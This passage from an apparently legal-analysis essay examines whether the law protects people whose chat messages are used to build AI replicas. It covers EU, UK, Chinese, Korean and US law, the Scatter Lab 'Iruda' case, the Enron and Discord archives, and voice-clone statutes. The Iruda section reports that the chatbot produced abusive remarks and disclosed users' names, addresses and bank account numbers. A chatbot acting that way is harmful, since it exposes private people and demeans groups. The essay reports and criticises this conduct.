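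*Phillips v Oloffs*, decided in July 2026, is closer to how someone might share a replica. A member of the Greenwich Yacht Club had campaigned against a former commodore over his mooring fees, both in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups and on a public website. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2026), the exemption covered the private groups but not the website, even though it had only a handful of visitors. By this reasoning, the exemption might still cover a bot in a closed group of friends but would not cover one on a public page, however few people used it. Showing that the exemption does not apply may achieve little, because the judge's provisional view was that the claim about the website was not worth a trial on its own, as Information Rights and Wrongs' *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out* reports.

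### When a company runs the replica

The last sentence of Recital 18 matters most for replicas because under it the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for other people's household activities. If Ben uploads Amy's messages to a hosted service, the regulation may cover the service even if he is exempt.

What Amy can demand depends on the company's role, which can change from one step to the next. The UK regulator's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* treats retrieval and sending personal data to outside services as distinct activities that different organisations may carry out. A company that uses the chats to improve its own models is probably a controller and needs its own legal ground. South Korean rulings against the chatbot company Scatter Lab illustrate this under that country's law. A company that only stores the file and runs the model on Ben's instructions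 is a processor. It must keep the data secure, but Amy's rights to objection and erasure apply against a controller. The only possible controller may be Ben, who is exempt, and this gap may be the biggest weakness in her position.

Van Mil and Quintais (2022) conclude that people who use Google Assistant are likely to be joint controllers with Google when the assistant collects other people's data, but they question whether this outcome is desirable. In *Data subjects as controllers*, Moerel and Storm argue that treating ordinary users as controllers violates the GDPR's principle of fairness.

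If the company is a controller, Amy can ask for a copy of her data and the names of those who received it. She can also object to any use that the company justifies by its own or its customer's legitimate interests. The company must then stop that use unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. If her objection succeeds, she can have the data erased.

Amy's best argument may be that the messages contain sensitive information. The GDPR protects information about health and sex life especially strictly, and the CJEU counted even Lindqvist's remark about the injured foot as health data. Eight thousand messages between lovers will almost certainly include such information. A company acting as controller would usually need Amy's explicit consent to use it, and Ben can't give that consent for her.

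The right to accuracy is harder to apply. Suppose the bot generates a line falsely saying that Amy had an affair. She could argue that this is false information about her, which the company must correct. The company could reply that the line is fiction, not a claim about the real Amy. That reply is fairly good if the service tells users that the bot's output is invented, but poor if it advertises how faithfully the bot reproduces people. Even if Amy won, deleting the line from a chat log wouldn't stop the model from generating it again.

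Erasure also raises a dispute about whether a trained model contains personal data at all. According to a note to Moerel and Storm's article, regulators in Hamburg and Denmark hold that language models don't, so people's rights don't apply to the model itself. This makes some sense for a general model trained on billions of pages, but much less for a model fine-tuned on one woman's messages. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's regulators together, gave a model fine-tuned to mimic an individual's voice as an example of one that can't count as anonymous. An ex.skill profile avoids the dispute because it is a readable description of a person.

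Amy also has to know about the upload before she can use any of these rights. Wellyanto and colleagues propose that messaging platforms notify the other person when someone connects a shared conversation to an AI assistant, and let that person refuse access for each conversation or revoke it later.

### China's exemption for personal affairs

China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) works similarly. Its opening articles forbid any organisation or individual to infringe people's rights in their personal information, and define processing broadly enough to include what Ben does. But Article 72 exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs.

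Lawyers who spoke to journalists in 2026 sounded stricter than this. Zhong, the Guangdong lawyer in Zhang's report, extended his warning about exes' chat records to their online posts. Fu Jian, director of a Henan law firm, told City News Service that training an AI on chat records or work emails without proper consent could lead to seven years in prison. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, told Caixin Global (2026) that companies may claim an employee's work but may not train AI on personal chat logs without consent.

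Fu and You were discussing workplace replicas, which an employer can't defend as a personal affair. Zhong was discussing replicas of exes, but Zhang's story doesn't mention the exemption for personal affairs, and it is unclear why that exemption wouldn't cover a replica that only its maker uses. Ben also seems unlikely to go to prison, because the offence involves selling, supplying or illegally obtaining personal information, and Amy sent him the messages herself. The risk would be higher if he passed the archive on.

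China's Civil Code gives Zhong's warning a firmer basis. It forbids anyone to process another person's private information without legal authority or that person's explicit consent, with no exception for personal affairs. Private information would presumably include a message about a miscarriage but not one about dinner. Amy might therefore have a better claim over a replica on a laptop in China than in Britain, although this too seems untested. The Code may also protect a recognisable voice or style, according to a June article by Caixin Global (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes the rules on human-like AI that took effect in July 2026. These rules are aimed at services, so they would not help her against a file on a laptop.

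### Copyright in letters and messages

When someone sends a letter, the recipient owns the paper but the writer keeps the copyright. This allowed J. D. Salinger to stop a biography by Ian Hamilton. Hamilton had found Salinger's unpublished letters in libraries, to which the recipients had given them, and he quoted or paraphrased several. When Salinger learned of this, he registered the letters, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Salinger v. Random House, Inc*, and asked for an injunction. A district judge refused, reasoning that Hamilton had taken very little protected expression and that this was fair use, the American exception for reasonable unlicensed copying. An appeals court reversed the decision in May 1987, according to Stanford's *Salinger v. Random House and Ian Hamilton*.

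Unpublished writing gets extra protection because authors may choose whether, when and in what form their words first appear, according to Brigham Young University's copyright guide. Congress softened this protection in 1992 by providing that a work's unpublished status doesn't by itself rule out fair use.

Copyright covers wording, but not facts, opinions or a manner of speaking. A profile stating that Amy sends voice messages at 2am and goes quiet after arguments does not infringe copyright. The ex.skill method, which reduces the messages to a description, is legally safer than retrieval or fine-tuning, which both copy her words. This distinction is rather arbitrary from Amy's point of view, since the description may be just as intrusive.

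Many of the 8,000 messages probably have no copyright. A work needs some originality, and "ok", "running late" and "love you too" have none. The US Copyright Office won't register short phrases, but in 2009 the CJEU held that an eleven-word extract could be protected if it expressed its author's own intellectual creation. A long message in which Amy explains why she is unhappy is almost certainly protected. She might try to claim the whole archive as a single work, but Ben wrote about half of it and nobody selected or arranged it.

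Pasting a protected message into a prompt or a training set makes a copy, so Ben needs a copyright exception. Many EU countries let individuals copy works for private, non-commercial use. Britain has had no general exception of this kind since a court quashed a short-lived one in 2015, though a judge might infer that anyone who sends a message allows some ordinary copying. In the US, Ben would rely on fair use. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of language models on published books was fair use. Ben's case is harder because Amy's messages are unpublished and he wants output that sounds like her, but his bot doesn't cost her any sales. No court appears to have decided whether feeding private messages to a model infringes copyright, but I would be surprised by a large award against him.

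Even a good claim may not be worth bringing. Writers of American works must normally register them before suing, and can't recover statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before registration. Amy's financial loss is close to zero. In *Copyright Law and the Management of J.D. Salinger's Literary Estate*, O'Neill (2013) argued that Salinger's lawyers had used his well-known wish for privacy to support marginal copyright claims. Amy would be doing much the same, since her real complaint isn't about copying.

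### Confidence and privacy

English law gives Amy a more direct claim, for breach of confidence. She has to show that the information was confidential, that Ben received it under a duty to keep it confidential, and that he used it without authority. Couples rarely sign confidentiality agreements, but courts can infer the duty from the relationship. In the 1960s a judge stopped the Duke of Argyll from publishing secrets that his former wife had told him during their marriage.

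A newer claim, misuse of private information, depends on whether Amy had a reasonable expectation of privacy and whether it outweighs the other side's rights, usually to free expression. Law360 reported that the Court of Appeal had rejected a claim on behalf of more than 1.6 million patients against Google and its AI company DeepMind, because not every patient would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The former commodore in *Phillips v Oloffs* lost on both confidence and privacy because he had already told club members the disputed information. If Amy has told the story of the break-up on Instagram, she will find it hard to claim that the story is private, though the rest of the archive may still be.

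Both claims work better against publication than against private use. Ben can say he has told nobody anything. Amy could make the respectable but new argument that the law of confidence also forbids unauthorised use, and that she never confided in him for this purpose.

Amy may also have a claim over things the bot invents. In 2006 the Court of Appeal considered a book about the singer Loreena McKennitt by a former friend, and held that a defendant can't defeat a privacy claim merely by showing that the private information is false. A published bot that invents an illness for Amy might therefore breach her privacy. If it invents something discreditable and people believe it, she might sue for libel.

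American law gives her less protection. The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and state privacy statutes mostly regulate businesses. The tort of intrusion requires prying, which Ben didn't do. Claims for public disclosure of private facts, or for portraying someone in a false light, require publicity to a wide audience, and some states don't recognise false light. The proposed NO FAKES Act concerns voices and likenesses and would not cover a bot that only writes text.

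The most helpful precedent for Amy comes from Germany. In October 2015 the Federal Court of Justice ordered a man to delete intimate photographs and films of a former lover, although she had agreed to them at the time. The case concerned his keeping the images, not publishing them. The court held that her consent lasted only as long as the relationship, and that the images gave him a power over her that violated her right of personality. A lower court had let him keep the everyday photographs, so the ruling may not extend to ordinary texts. A sexual replica built from intimate messages would be a natural test of how far the ruling extends. The household exemption would be no defence, because the claim doesn't depend on data protection law.

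### From the laptop to the public web

While the replica stays on the laptop, only Ben could be liable, because the company that released the model never receives the messages. Data protection law probably doesn't apply to him, and any copyright infringement would be technical and worth very little in damages. Amy's best chance is a personality or privacy claim in Germany or China over the most intimate messages, or an English claim that simulation is an unauthorised use of what she told him in confidence. This assumes that she sent him the messages. If he took them from her phone after the break-up, he may have committed an offence before he built the replica.

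If Ben uploads the archive to a hosted service, he discloses it to the company that runs the service, which strengthens a claim for breach of confidence. The company then has duties under the GDPR, and if it is a controller, Amy can demand erasure and claim compensation for unlawful use. Its position on copyright is also weaker than Ben's, since an exception for an individual's private copying may not cover a business. The company's terms will often have Ben promise that he has the right to upload the material. That promise may let the company recover money from him, but it can't replace Amy's consent. The main untested points are whether the company is a controller and whether the upload ends Ben's own exemption. Amy can write to the company before either is settled, and it may well prefer to delete Ben's bot rather than argue.

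Publishing the bot changes Ben's legal position the most. Under *Lindqvist* he loses the household exemption, so he becomes a controller who needs a legal ground, and Amy can use her data rights against him directly. He might call the bot journalism or art, for which the GDPR allows exceptions. *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability to Restrict the Application*, by Lindahl, describes a July 2026 ruling that the label alone is not enough. A Swedish publishing certificate no longer takes a database outside the GDPR unless the activity is genuinely journalistic. If the bot repeats Amy's longer messages, Ben is also publishing them for the first time, as Hamilton did with Salinger's letters. Publication also makes Amy's confidence and privacy claims in England much stronger and lets her use the American torts that require publicity.

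Even then, a bot that imitates Amy without quoting her might not infringe copyright. The law also has not settled who is responsible for a defamatory sentence that neither Ben nor the company wrote or expected, particularly if a stranger's question prompted it.

### What changes when the person dies

If Amy dies, she loses most of this protection. The GDPR covers only the living, though member states may make their own rules about the data of the dead. France, for example, lets people leave instructions for theirs. English law doesn't allow a libel claim on behalf of the dead, and American privacy claims mostly end at death. O'Neill assumed only that some of Salinger's rights to privacy, publicity and reputation might have survived his death, but pointed out that fair use would not limit any that did.

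Copyright then becomes more important, because it generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death and passes to the heirs. Amy's parents could use it against Ben if they inherited her estate. If Ben were her widower and sole heir, he would own the copyright instead, and her parents could not use it to stop him.

In China, Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives consult, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. It sets no order of priority for relatives who disagree, so a daughter who wants to build a chatbot of the dead person from their messages and a son who wants the messages deleted could both rely on it.

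Living correspondents keep their own rights. If Amy's phone contains her sister's messages, the sister still owns the copyright in any that are original enough to qualify. In Europe, she can also exercise her data rights against a company that controls the data behind the deadbot, regardless of what Amy or her heirs agreed to.

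## Chat archives reused by companies, leaked, or left by closed services

Ben made his replica from a single chat that he already had, but companies hold far larger archives. The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab used hundreds of thousands of people's private chats to build a chatbot. It collected them through Science of Love, an app that claimed to work out whether somebody liked you. Users exported a chat from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, and paid about $4.50 for a report based on things like how fast the other person replied, who texted first and which emojis they used. A second Scatter Lab app, Text At, also collected KakaoTalk chats.

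In December 2020 Scatter Lab launched Iruda (also spelled Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. Iruda made headlines first for abusive remarks about gay and disabled people, then for giving out personal details. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that its answers included app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers, which is how the public learned where the training data came from. The company closed the service in January 2021.

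### Real messages as replies

Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion chat messages without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database, and Iruda answered by choosing one of those. These findings come from South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, as described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

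Iruda's replies were themselves old messages, whereas a present-day replica with retrieval uses old messages to write a new one. Someone who flirted with Iruda was reading words that a real woman had typed to somebody else, perhaps her boyfriend.

The archive held 9.4 billion sentences from the chats of about 600,000 users, according to the regulator's decision as summarised in a Korean law journal article, *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021). That averages nearly 16,000 sentences per user, roughly the number of messages in Ben and Amy's whole chat. News reports disagree about the archive's size. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* opens with 600,000 conversations but later refers to 600,000 users.

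The company had also published some of the material itself. From October 2019 to January 2021, anyone could download AI models it had put on GitHub, together with 1,431 sentences from KakaoTalk, a tiny fraction of the full archive. The sentences included 22 first names, 34 names of districts or neighbourhoods, and whether the people talking were friends or lovers.

### What the regulator decided

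In April 2021 the Commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. It had never before punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

Most of the argument was about consent. The privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" as a purpose, and Scatter Lab treated anyone who logged in as having agreed. Asia Economy reported in January that the company saw "no legal issue" with this. The Commission held that nobody could have foreseen Iruda from that phrase. According to Park, it also doubted that users had agreed to a new service that could reveal their conversations to other people. The question was contested at the time, and the Commission's chairman said that "even the experts did not agree".

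Jo lists other violations by Scatter Lab. The company had handled information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent. It had also not destroyed the data of people who closed their accounts, and had neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of people inactive for over a year. If a woman uploaded a chat to find out whether a man liked her and then stopped using the app, the chat could still have been in the archive years later.

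The penalty works out at about 170 won, or 15 US cents, per user. Korean law has since become tougher. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that the larger kind of penalty was capped at 3 percent of revenue related to the violation until 2023, when the cap became 3 percent of total revenue. The company now has to prove that any revenue it wants to exclude is unrelated to the violation.

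### The damages case

Users began organising a lawsuit while the regulator was still investigating. By the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 people had signed up on a website for joint lawsuits, according to Kang, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025.

Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court found no clear and meaningful consent and rejected two other defences. Scatter Lab had argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, meaning that it had altered or removed identifying details so that the data no longer pointed to a particular person without extra information. It had also argued that training the chatbot was scientific research. Scatter Lab needed to win both arguments because Article 28-2 of the Act lets a company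 process pseudonymised information without consent for statistics, scientific research or archiving in the public interest.

The first defence was weak. If, as the regulator found, names, phone numbers and addresses went into the training data unaltered, it is hard to see what Scatter Lab had pseudonymised. The research defence was stronger. The Act counts privately funded research as scientific research, and Park, a partner at a Seoul law firm, thought in 2021 that the exception allowed companies to pseudonymise data to develop new services. But Scatter Lab had gone beyond developing a model and was running a product that sent people's messages to strangers. It would be a stretch to call that research.

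The court awarded between 100,000 won ($73) and 400,000 won per person (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July. Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal, and no appeal judgment seems to have come out since.

The Act has no class action for damages, according to Chambers, although lawyers and journalists call this case a class action. People have to bring their own claims, so those who did not join get nothing from this judgment. If all of the roughly 300 people who first came forward had received the top award, Scatter Lab would have owed 120 million won, a little more than the regulator's penalty. Paying even the lowest award to all 600,000 users would have cost 60 billion won. A company that reuses an archive can therefore expect to compensate only a very small share of the people whose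 messages are in it, even if it loses in court.

The ruling also leaves room for a more careful company to reuse people's messages. Five weeks later, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) set aside a judgment in favour of five customers who had sued a mobile phone company. One of them had asked the company to stop pseudonymising their personal data for research, statistics or public archives, and the company had refused. According to the campaign group Open Net (2025), the court held that pseudonymisation doesn't count as processing, so the right to stop processing doesn't cover it. Open Net called this illogical, because the Act's definition of processing includes editing. If a company removes the identifying details properly and its work really is research, it may not need anyone's consent, and the people who wrote the messages may have no way to object beforehand.

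Park pointed out, though, that finding and removing all the personal information in free text is very difficult, and suggested that companies shouldn't be punished for leaving some in unless they did so deliberately or through gross negligence. That would be reasonable for a stray phone number, but harsh on someone whose friends could recognise her from the story she told.

### The people who never used the app

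Science of Love needed both sides of a chat because its purpose was to analyse the other person. That person may not have installed the app, seen its privacy policy or heard of Scatter Lab. In many cases the user presumably didn't tell them, since someone checking whether a friend likes them probably wouldn't want the friend to know.

The 600,000 users are therefore only some of the people whose words Scatter Lab used. If most of them uploaded a chat with at least one person who wasn't a user, the total was over a million. The regulator asked whether users had understood what they were agreeing to, which was enough to decide the case against the company. But even if the consent form had fully described Iruda and included a separate box to tick, users could have agreed only to the use of their own messages, not those of the people they were writing to.

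A correspondent would also struggle to claim damages, because they would first have to find out that someone else had uploaded the chat, perhaps years ago and perhaps after the two had stopped speaking. Users could check whether they had an account. The most practical remedy would be to remove the other person's messages before storing a chat, as Tinder and Hinge do with their exports. Science of Love could not have done this, because it needed those messages to tell users whether the other person loved them.

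Iruda had an invented name and biography, and its replies came from a very large number of women, so it wasn't a replica of one particular person. A woman whose messages were used could complain that strangers were reading what she had written in confidence, but not that Iruda had misrepresented her, because it wasn't presented as her. A bot that imitates an ex-partner causes almost the opposite problem, since its one reader has usually seen the real messages already, and the ex never wrote the new ones.

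The case is good evidence about companies that collect chats for one purpose and use them for another, and it shows that correspondents can lose their privacy without doing anything. It doesn't settle whether imitating a person is wrong. It has little bearing on a replica that stays on its maker's laptop, but would be very relevant to a company that offered ex-partner bots and kept the uploaded chats to improve its product.

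### Enron, Discord and the difference a name makes

The best-known archive of other people's messages comes from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Federal regulators investigating the company published its employees' email in 2003. Researchers cleaned it up, and the most widely used version contains about half a million messages from the mailboxes of some 150 people, most of them senior managers. Neither the employees nor the spouses, friends and business contacts who wrote to them had agreed to publication. The maintainers of that version later removed messages at the request of some employees, but older copies still circulate.

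For two decades people have used the Enron emails to test spam filters, study office networks and train language models. They were part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text released in 2020. In 2017 the artists Tega Brain and Sam Lavigne made a piece that sends subscribers the emails in order, as if they worked at Enron. None of these uses imitates a particular employee. In a general language model's training data, the Enron emails are mixed with billions of other sentences, so a user who asks for a polite invoice reminder won't get one in a particular employee's style.

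But the archive is sorted by mailbox, so anyone who wanted to imitate that trader would only need to open the right folder. Fine-tuning a small model on someone's sent mail costs a few dollars, and making an ex.skill profile costs less. General training and imitation can start from the same file, but imitation requires the builder to keep track of who wrote what, which general training hardly needs.

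Scraped chats are more worrying when they can be searched by user. In April 2024, a website called Spy.pet was selling access to what it claimed were billions of messages from Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. A customer could look up a user and see what that person had written across many servers (Discord's name for its communities). Discord banned the accounts involved, but a list of a stranger's messages is most of what someone needs to build a replica of them.

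In 2025 researchers in Brazil released a collection of about two billion messages from more than 3,000 public Discord servers, with pseudonyms in place of usernames. How well this protects people depends on how the pseudonyms are assigned. If all of one person's messages carry the same pseudonym, someone can still gather them and build an imitation of that person without knowing their name. The imitation would have the person's spelling, jokes and opinions, and somebody from the same server might well recognise them. Giving each message a new pseudonym makes it hard to collect one person's writing, but it also prevents researchers from following a conversation.

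Scraping these servers can breach privacy in Nissenbaum's sense, even though they were open to anyone. Defenders of scraping can say that members of an open server had no reason to expect privacy, which is fair about reading the messages. But a person chatting in a public group of 2,000 people still expects most messages to scroll away and be forgotten.

Leaked and officially released emails can also be used to simulate the people who wrote them. After a congressional committee released emails from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, two developers put them into Jmail, a copy of Gmail's interface, in November 2025 so that visitors could browse them. This helps the public read evidence, and the correspondents include powerful people whose dealings deserve attention. A bot that answered as Epstein would add no evidence and could easily mislead readers by inventing a meeting or an accusation involving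 someone who appears in the emails.

Well-documented cases of someone building a replica of a private person from leaked messages are hard to find, but such replicas aren't necessarily rare. Anyone who builds one has good reason to keep quiet, and the target would normally have no way to find out.

### When the company is sold or closes

People who upload a chat usually consider whether they trust the company, but not who might own it in five years. A chatbot start-up that fails may have little worth selling except its code and its users' conversations. Even a start-up that never made chatbots leaves behind years of workplace messages and email. These records are useful to AI developers because they show how people do office work, and a buyer who kept the names could also build replicas of the staff.

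Under the GDPR, the original limits on what the data can be used for still apply after a sale. The buyer becomes responsible for the messages and needs a legal ground for what it does with them. If the seller collected chats to run a farewell bot, the buyer can't simply train a sales assistant on them. South Korea's privacy act likewise restricts the buyer of a business to the purpose for which the seller collected the data. These rules are clear enough, but enforcing them depends on somebody noticing what a small buyer does with an old database.

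American law relies more on what the company promised. Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000, had told customers it would never share their information, then tried to sell its customer list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued. The dispute ended when a Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Congress later changed the bankruptcy code to cover sales of customer data that a company's privacy policy forbids. Either the sale must be made to comply with the policy, or a judge must review it with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman.

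This protection has two large gaps. First, a company can avoid it by writing in its policy that user data may pass to a buyer, and many do. Second, the code's definition of personal information starts with what an individual gave the company to get a product or service for personal or household use. An employee's messages on the company's chat system don't fit that description, because the employee wasn't a customer. Amy's messages probably don't either, because Ben uploaded them.

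The sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe raised the same difficulty with DNA data. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and that summer a non-profit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the business for $305 million and promised to follow the existing privacy policies. Customers could delete their own data before or after the sale, but their siblings, who share much of the same DNA, had no account to delete. People whose messages are in someone else's chat log are in a similar position, except that the log also contains their own words.

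A company that closes without a buyer should delete its archive, but a closing company often has no staff left to do it. The Scatter Lab case shows that even a financially healthy company may keep the data of people who stopped using its service long ago. Former users of a replica service who want their chats deleted would do better to ask while the company still has staff to respond.

### Whether a trained model still holds the messages

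Deleting the archive may not be enough if the company has already trained a model on it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, both directly from the model and through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract the data.

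Iruda's response database would clearly have failed the test, since it consisted of real messages. A model fine-tuned to write like Amy should also fail, like the voice-mimicking model in the Board's example. General models are harder to classify. In 2022 Jie Huang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested models that had trained on the Enron emails and found that they had memorised some email addresses. The models could often complete an address when given the text that came before it in the original email. They were much worse at producing the right address from a person's name alone, so a stranger trying to look somebody up would usually have failed. Regulators could reasonably disagree about whether the remaining chance of finding an address is insignificant.

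The Board also considered what happens if the training was illegal. If the model still contains personal data and the same company keeps using it, the regulator has to judge how far the original violation affects the later use. If another company takes the model over, it should check how the developer got the data, in as much detail as the risk to the people in the training set requires. A buyer of a failed chatbot company would be in this position. But if the model really is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier violation doesn't make its later use unlawful.

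That last rule is logical, since data protection law is about personal data. It also means that a company could train on chats it had no right to use, pay a fine and keep the model. A correspondent may still find this tolerable if nobody can get her messages out of the model, because her secrets stay private even though she has lost control over her words. The rule is less reassuring to people who object to any use of their messages.

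### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model built with users' data. In January 2021, the month Iruda closed, the FTC announced a settlement with the photo storage app Everalbum, which had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

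South Korea went further in January 2025, after Kakao Pay had passed the data of about 40 million people to the Chinese payment company Alipay. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, Alipay used the data to calculate a score for Apple's payment service without telling people or asking for their consent, and the regulator ordered it to erase the scoring model. The article contrasts this order with Europe, where regulators had so far concentrated on the underlying data. The Korean regulator also fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (PIPC, 2025). *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to that fine in June 2026 because the customers could not be said to have consented.

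Such orders take away what the company gained from the violation, so they probably deter companies better than a penalty of 15 cents per user. But they destroy the whole model. Alipay's model produced one kind of score, so the company lost only that score. A language model trained on a billion conversations may have cost a great deal to build and may serve millions of people, so a regulator is unlikely to order its destruction because one correspondent objects. Retraining it without her messages would be fairer to everyone else but nearly as expensive.

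Replicas are much easier to delete, and a company that keeps each one separate has no good excuse for refusing. Copies held by other people are harder to delete. Scatter Lab promised in January 2021 to scrap Iruda's response database and model, and it launched a new version of the chatbot in October 2022. But its earlier models and the 1,431 sentences had already been on GitHub for over a year when it made that promise, and anyone who downloaded them may still have both.

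## Laws on cloned voices, likenesses and personalities

Almost none of the laws and bills aimed specifically at replicas cover Ben's replica of Amy if it only writes text. More of them apply if he gives it her voice or face, but in most places only once he shares it or a company sells it. Legislators wrote these laws and bills mainly with fake songs, advertisements and videos in mind, and the rules are poorly suited to a chatbot that imitates how a particular person texts.

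### The right of publicity

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled that Abigail Roberson, a teenager, had no claim against a flour company that had put her portrait on thousands of posters without her permission. The decision was unpopular, and a year later the state legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Most American states now recognise some right to control the commercial use of one's name, face or voice, usually called the right of publicity.

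Judges have applied this right to imitations as well as recordings. In the 1980s Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product wrongs the singer under California law. The agency hadn't used any recording of Midler, so the court's reasoning applies easily to a voice clone.

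Two other cases come closer to protecting a manner or personality. In 1983 Johnny Carson won an appeal against a company that rented out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, though it had used only the phrase that introduced his television show. In 1992 another court let Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board like the show's. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the ruling let celebrities control anything that reminded the public of them.

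A company that sold a text-only chatbot of a famous person could therefore lose a lawsuit in some states, most simply because it would be using the person's name to sell a product. Amy has a weaker claim, because Ben sells nothing and a company that hosts his bot doesn't use her name to attract customers. Some states also require the person's identity to have commercial value.

Several states have updated their laws for AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices and lets people sue the makers of tools whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. A California law that took effect in 2025 restricts replicas of dead performers in films and recordings. Protection after death lasts 40 years in New York, for people whose identity had commercial value, and 100 years in Indiana, while some states offer none.

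### Two voice actors and their clones

The New York law that was passed after Roberson's case has helped two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, whose voices a company cloned. Clients approached them on Fiverr, a site for freelancers, and paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400 to record scripts. By the actors' account, the clients promised to use the recordings only internally, for research in his case and for test radio scripts in hers. The clients turned out to work for Lovo, which sells synthetic voices. The actors later found clones of their voices on sale as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and Lehrman heard his on a podcast about the dangers of AI.

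In July 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. Copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, but not new sounds that imitate them. He let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract, deceptive business practices and violation of New York's publicity law, which now protects voices too. He rejected Lovo's argument that the publicity law doesn't cover digital clones. At this early stage the judge had to assume that the actors' account was true, so he did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

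The ruling is encouraging for ordinary people, since neither actor was a celebrity and Lovo's customers never saw their real names. But it would not help Amy if Ben cloned her voice and listened to it alone, because that is neither advertising nor trade. If he paid a company every month to generate her voice, she could argue that the company was using it for trade, but that argument seems untested.

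### What the NO FAKES Act would cover

The NO FAKES Act would add a federal right to these state laws. The bill introduced in May 2026 was the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. The version it sent to the full Senate, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, would give every individual, famous or not, a property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness.

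It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The replica must be in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission, and must show a performance or appearance that never happened or materially alter a real one. Text doesn't qualify, however well it reproduces somebody's jokes and spelling, and a cartoon avatar probably doesn't either. If Ben had his bot's replies read aloud, they would meet the definition in Amy's voice but not in a stock voice.

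That alone wouldn't make Ben liable. The bill makes people liable for two things: making an unauthorised replica available to the public, and offering the public a product made or marketed for producing unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, says that anyone who produces an unauthorised replica can be liable, but the bill's list doesn't include private production. Ben could therefore keep a clone of Amy's voice on his laptop without breaking this law. He could probably also send one cloned voice message to her mother. A court might count that as "distribution", but the clause as a whole is about making replicas available to the public.

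The rule on products would apply to a website that sold a named singer's voice without permission. It would rarely apply to a general voice-cloning service, which isn't designed to copy anyone in particular, and the bill expressly protects tools that are merely capable of producing replicas. An app advertised as bringing back "your ex's voice" is harder to classify, because each customer has a specific person in mind but the company doesn't name anyone. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok among the bill's supporters, and the protection for general tools may be one reason they support it.

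### Who could sue, and what counts as permission

The person simulated could sue. So could anyone who had acquired the right by licence or inheritance, the parent or guardian of a simulated minor, and a record company with an exclusive contract for a singer whose voice someone cloned. An individual who published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. An online service that hadn't made a good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. A fixed minimum would help Amy more than it would help a star, because she would struggle to prove that a clone of her voice had cost her any income. If the uploader was anonymous, she could have a court clerk order the platform to identify them. Labelling the replica as AI-generated wouldn't protect the uploader from liability.

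The bill requires a licence to be in writing, be signed and describe the intended uses in reasonable detail. A living adult can grant one for at most ten years. A minor's licence can last at most five years, ends when the minor turns 18 and needs a court's approval. Union agreements that deal with replicas can set different terms.

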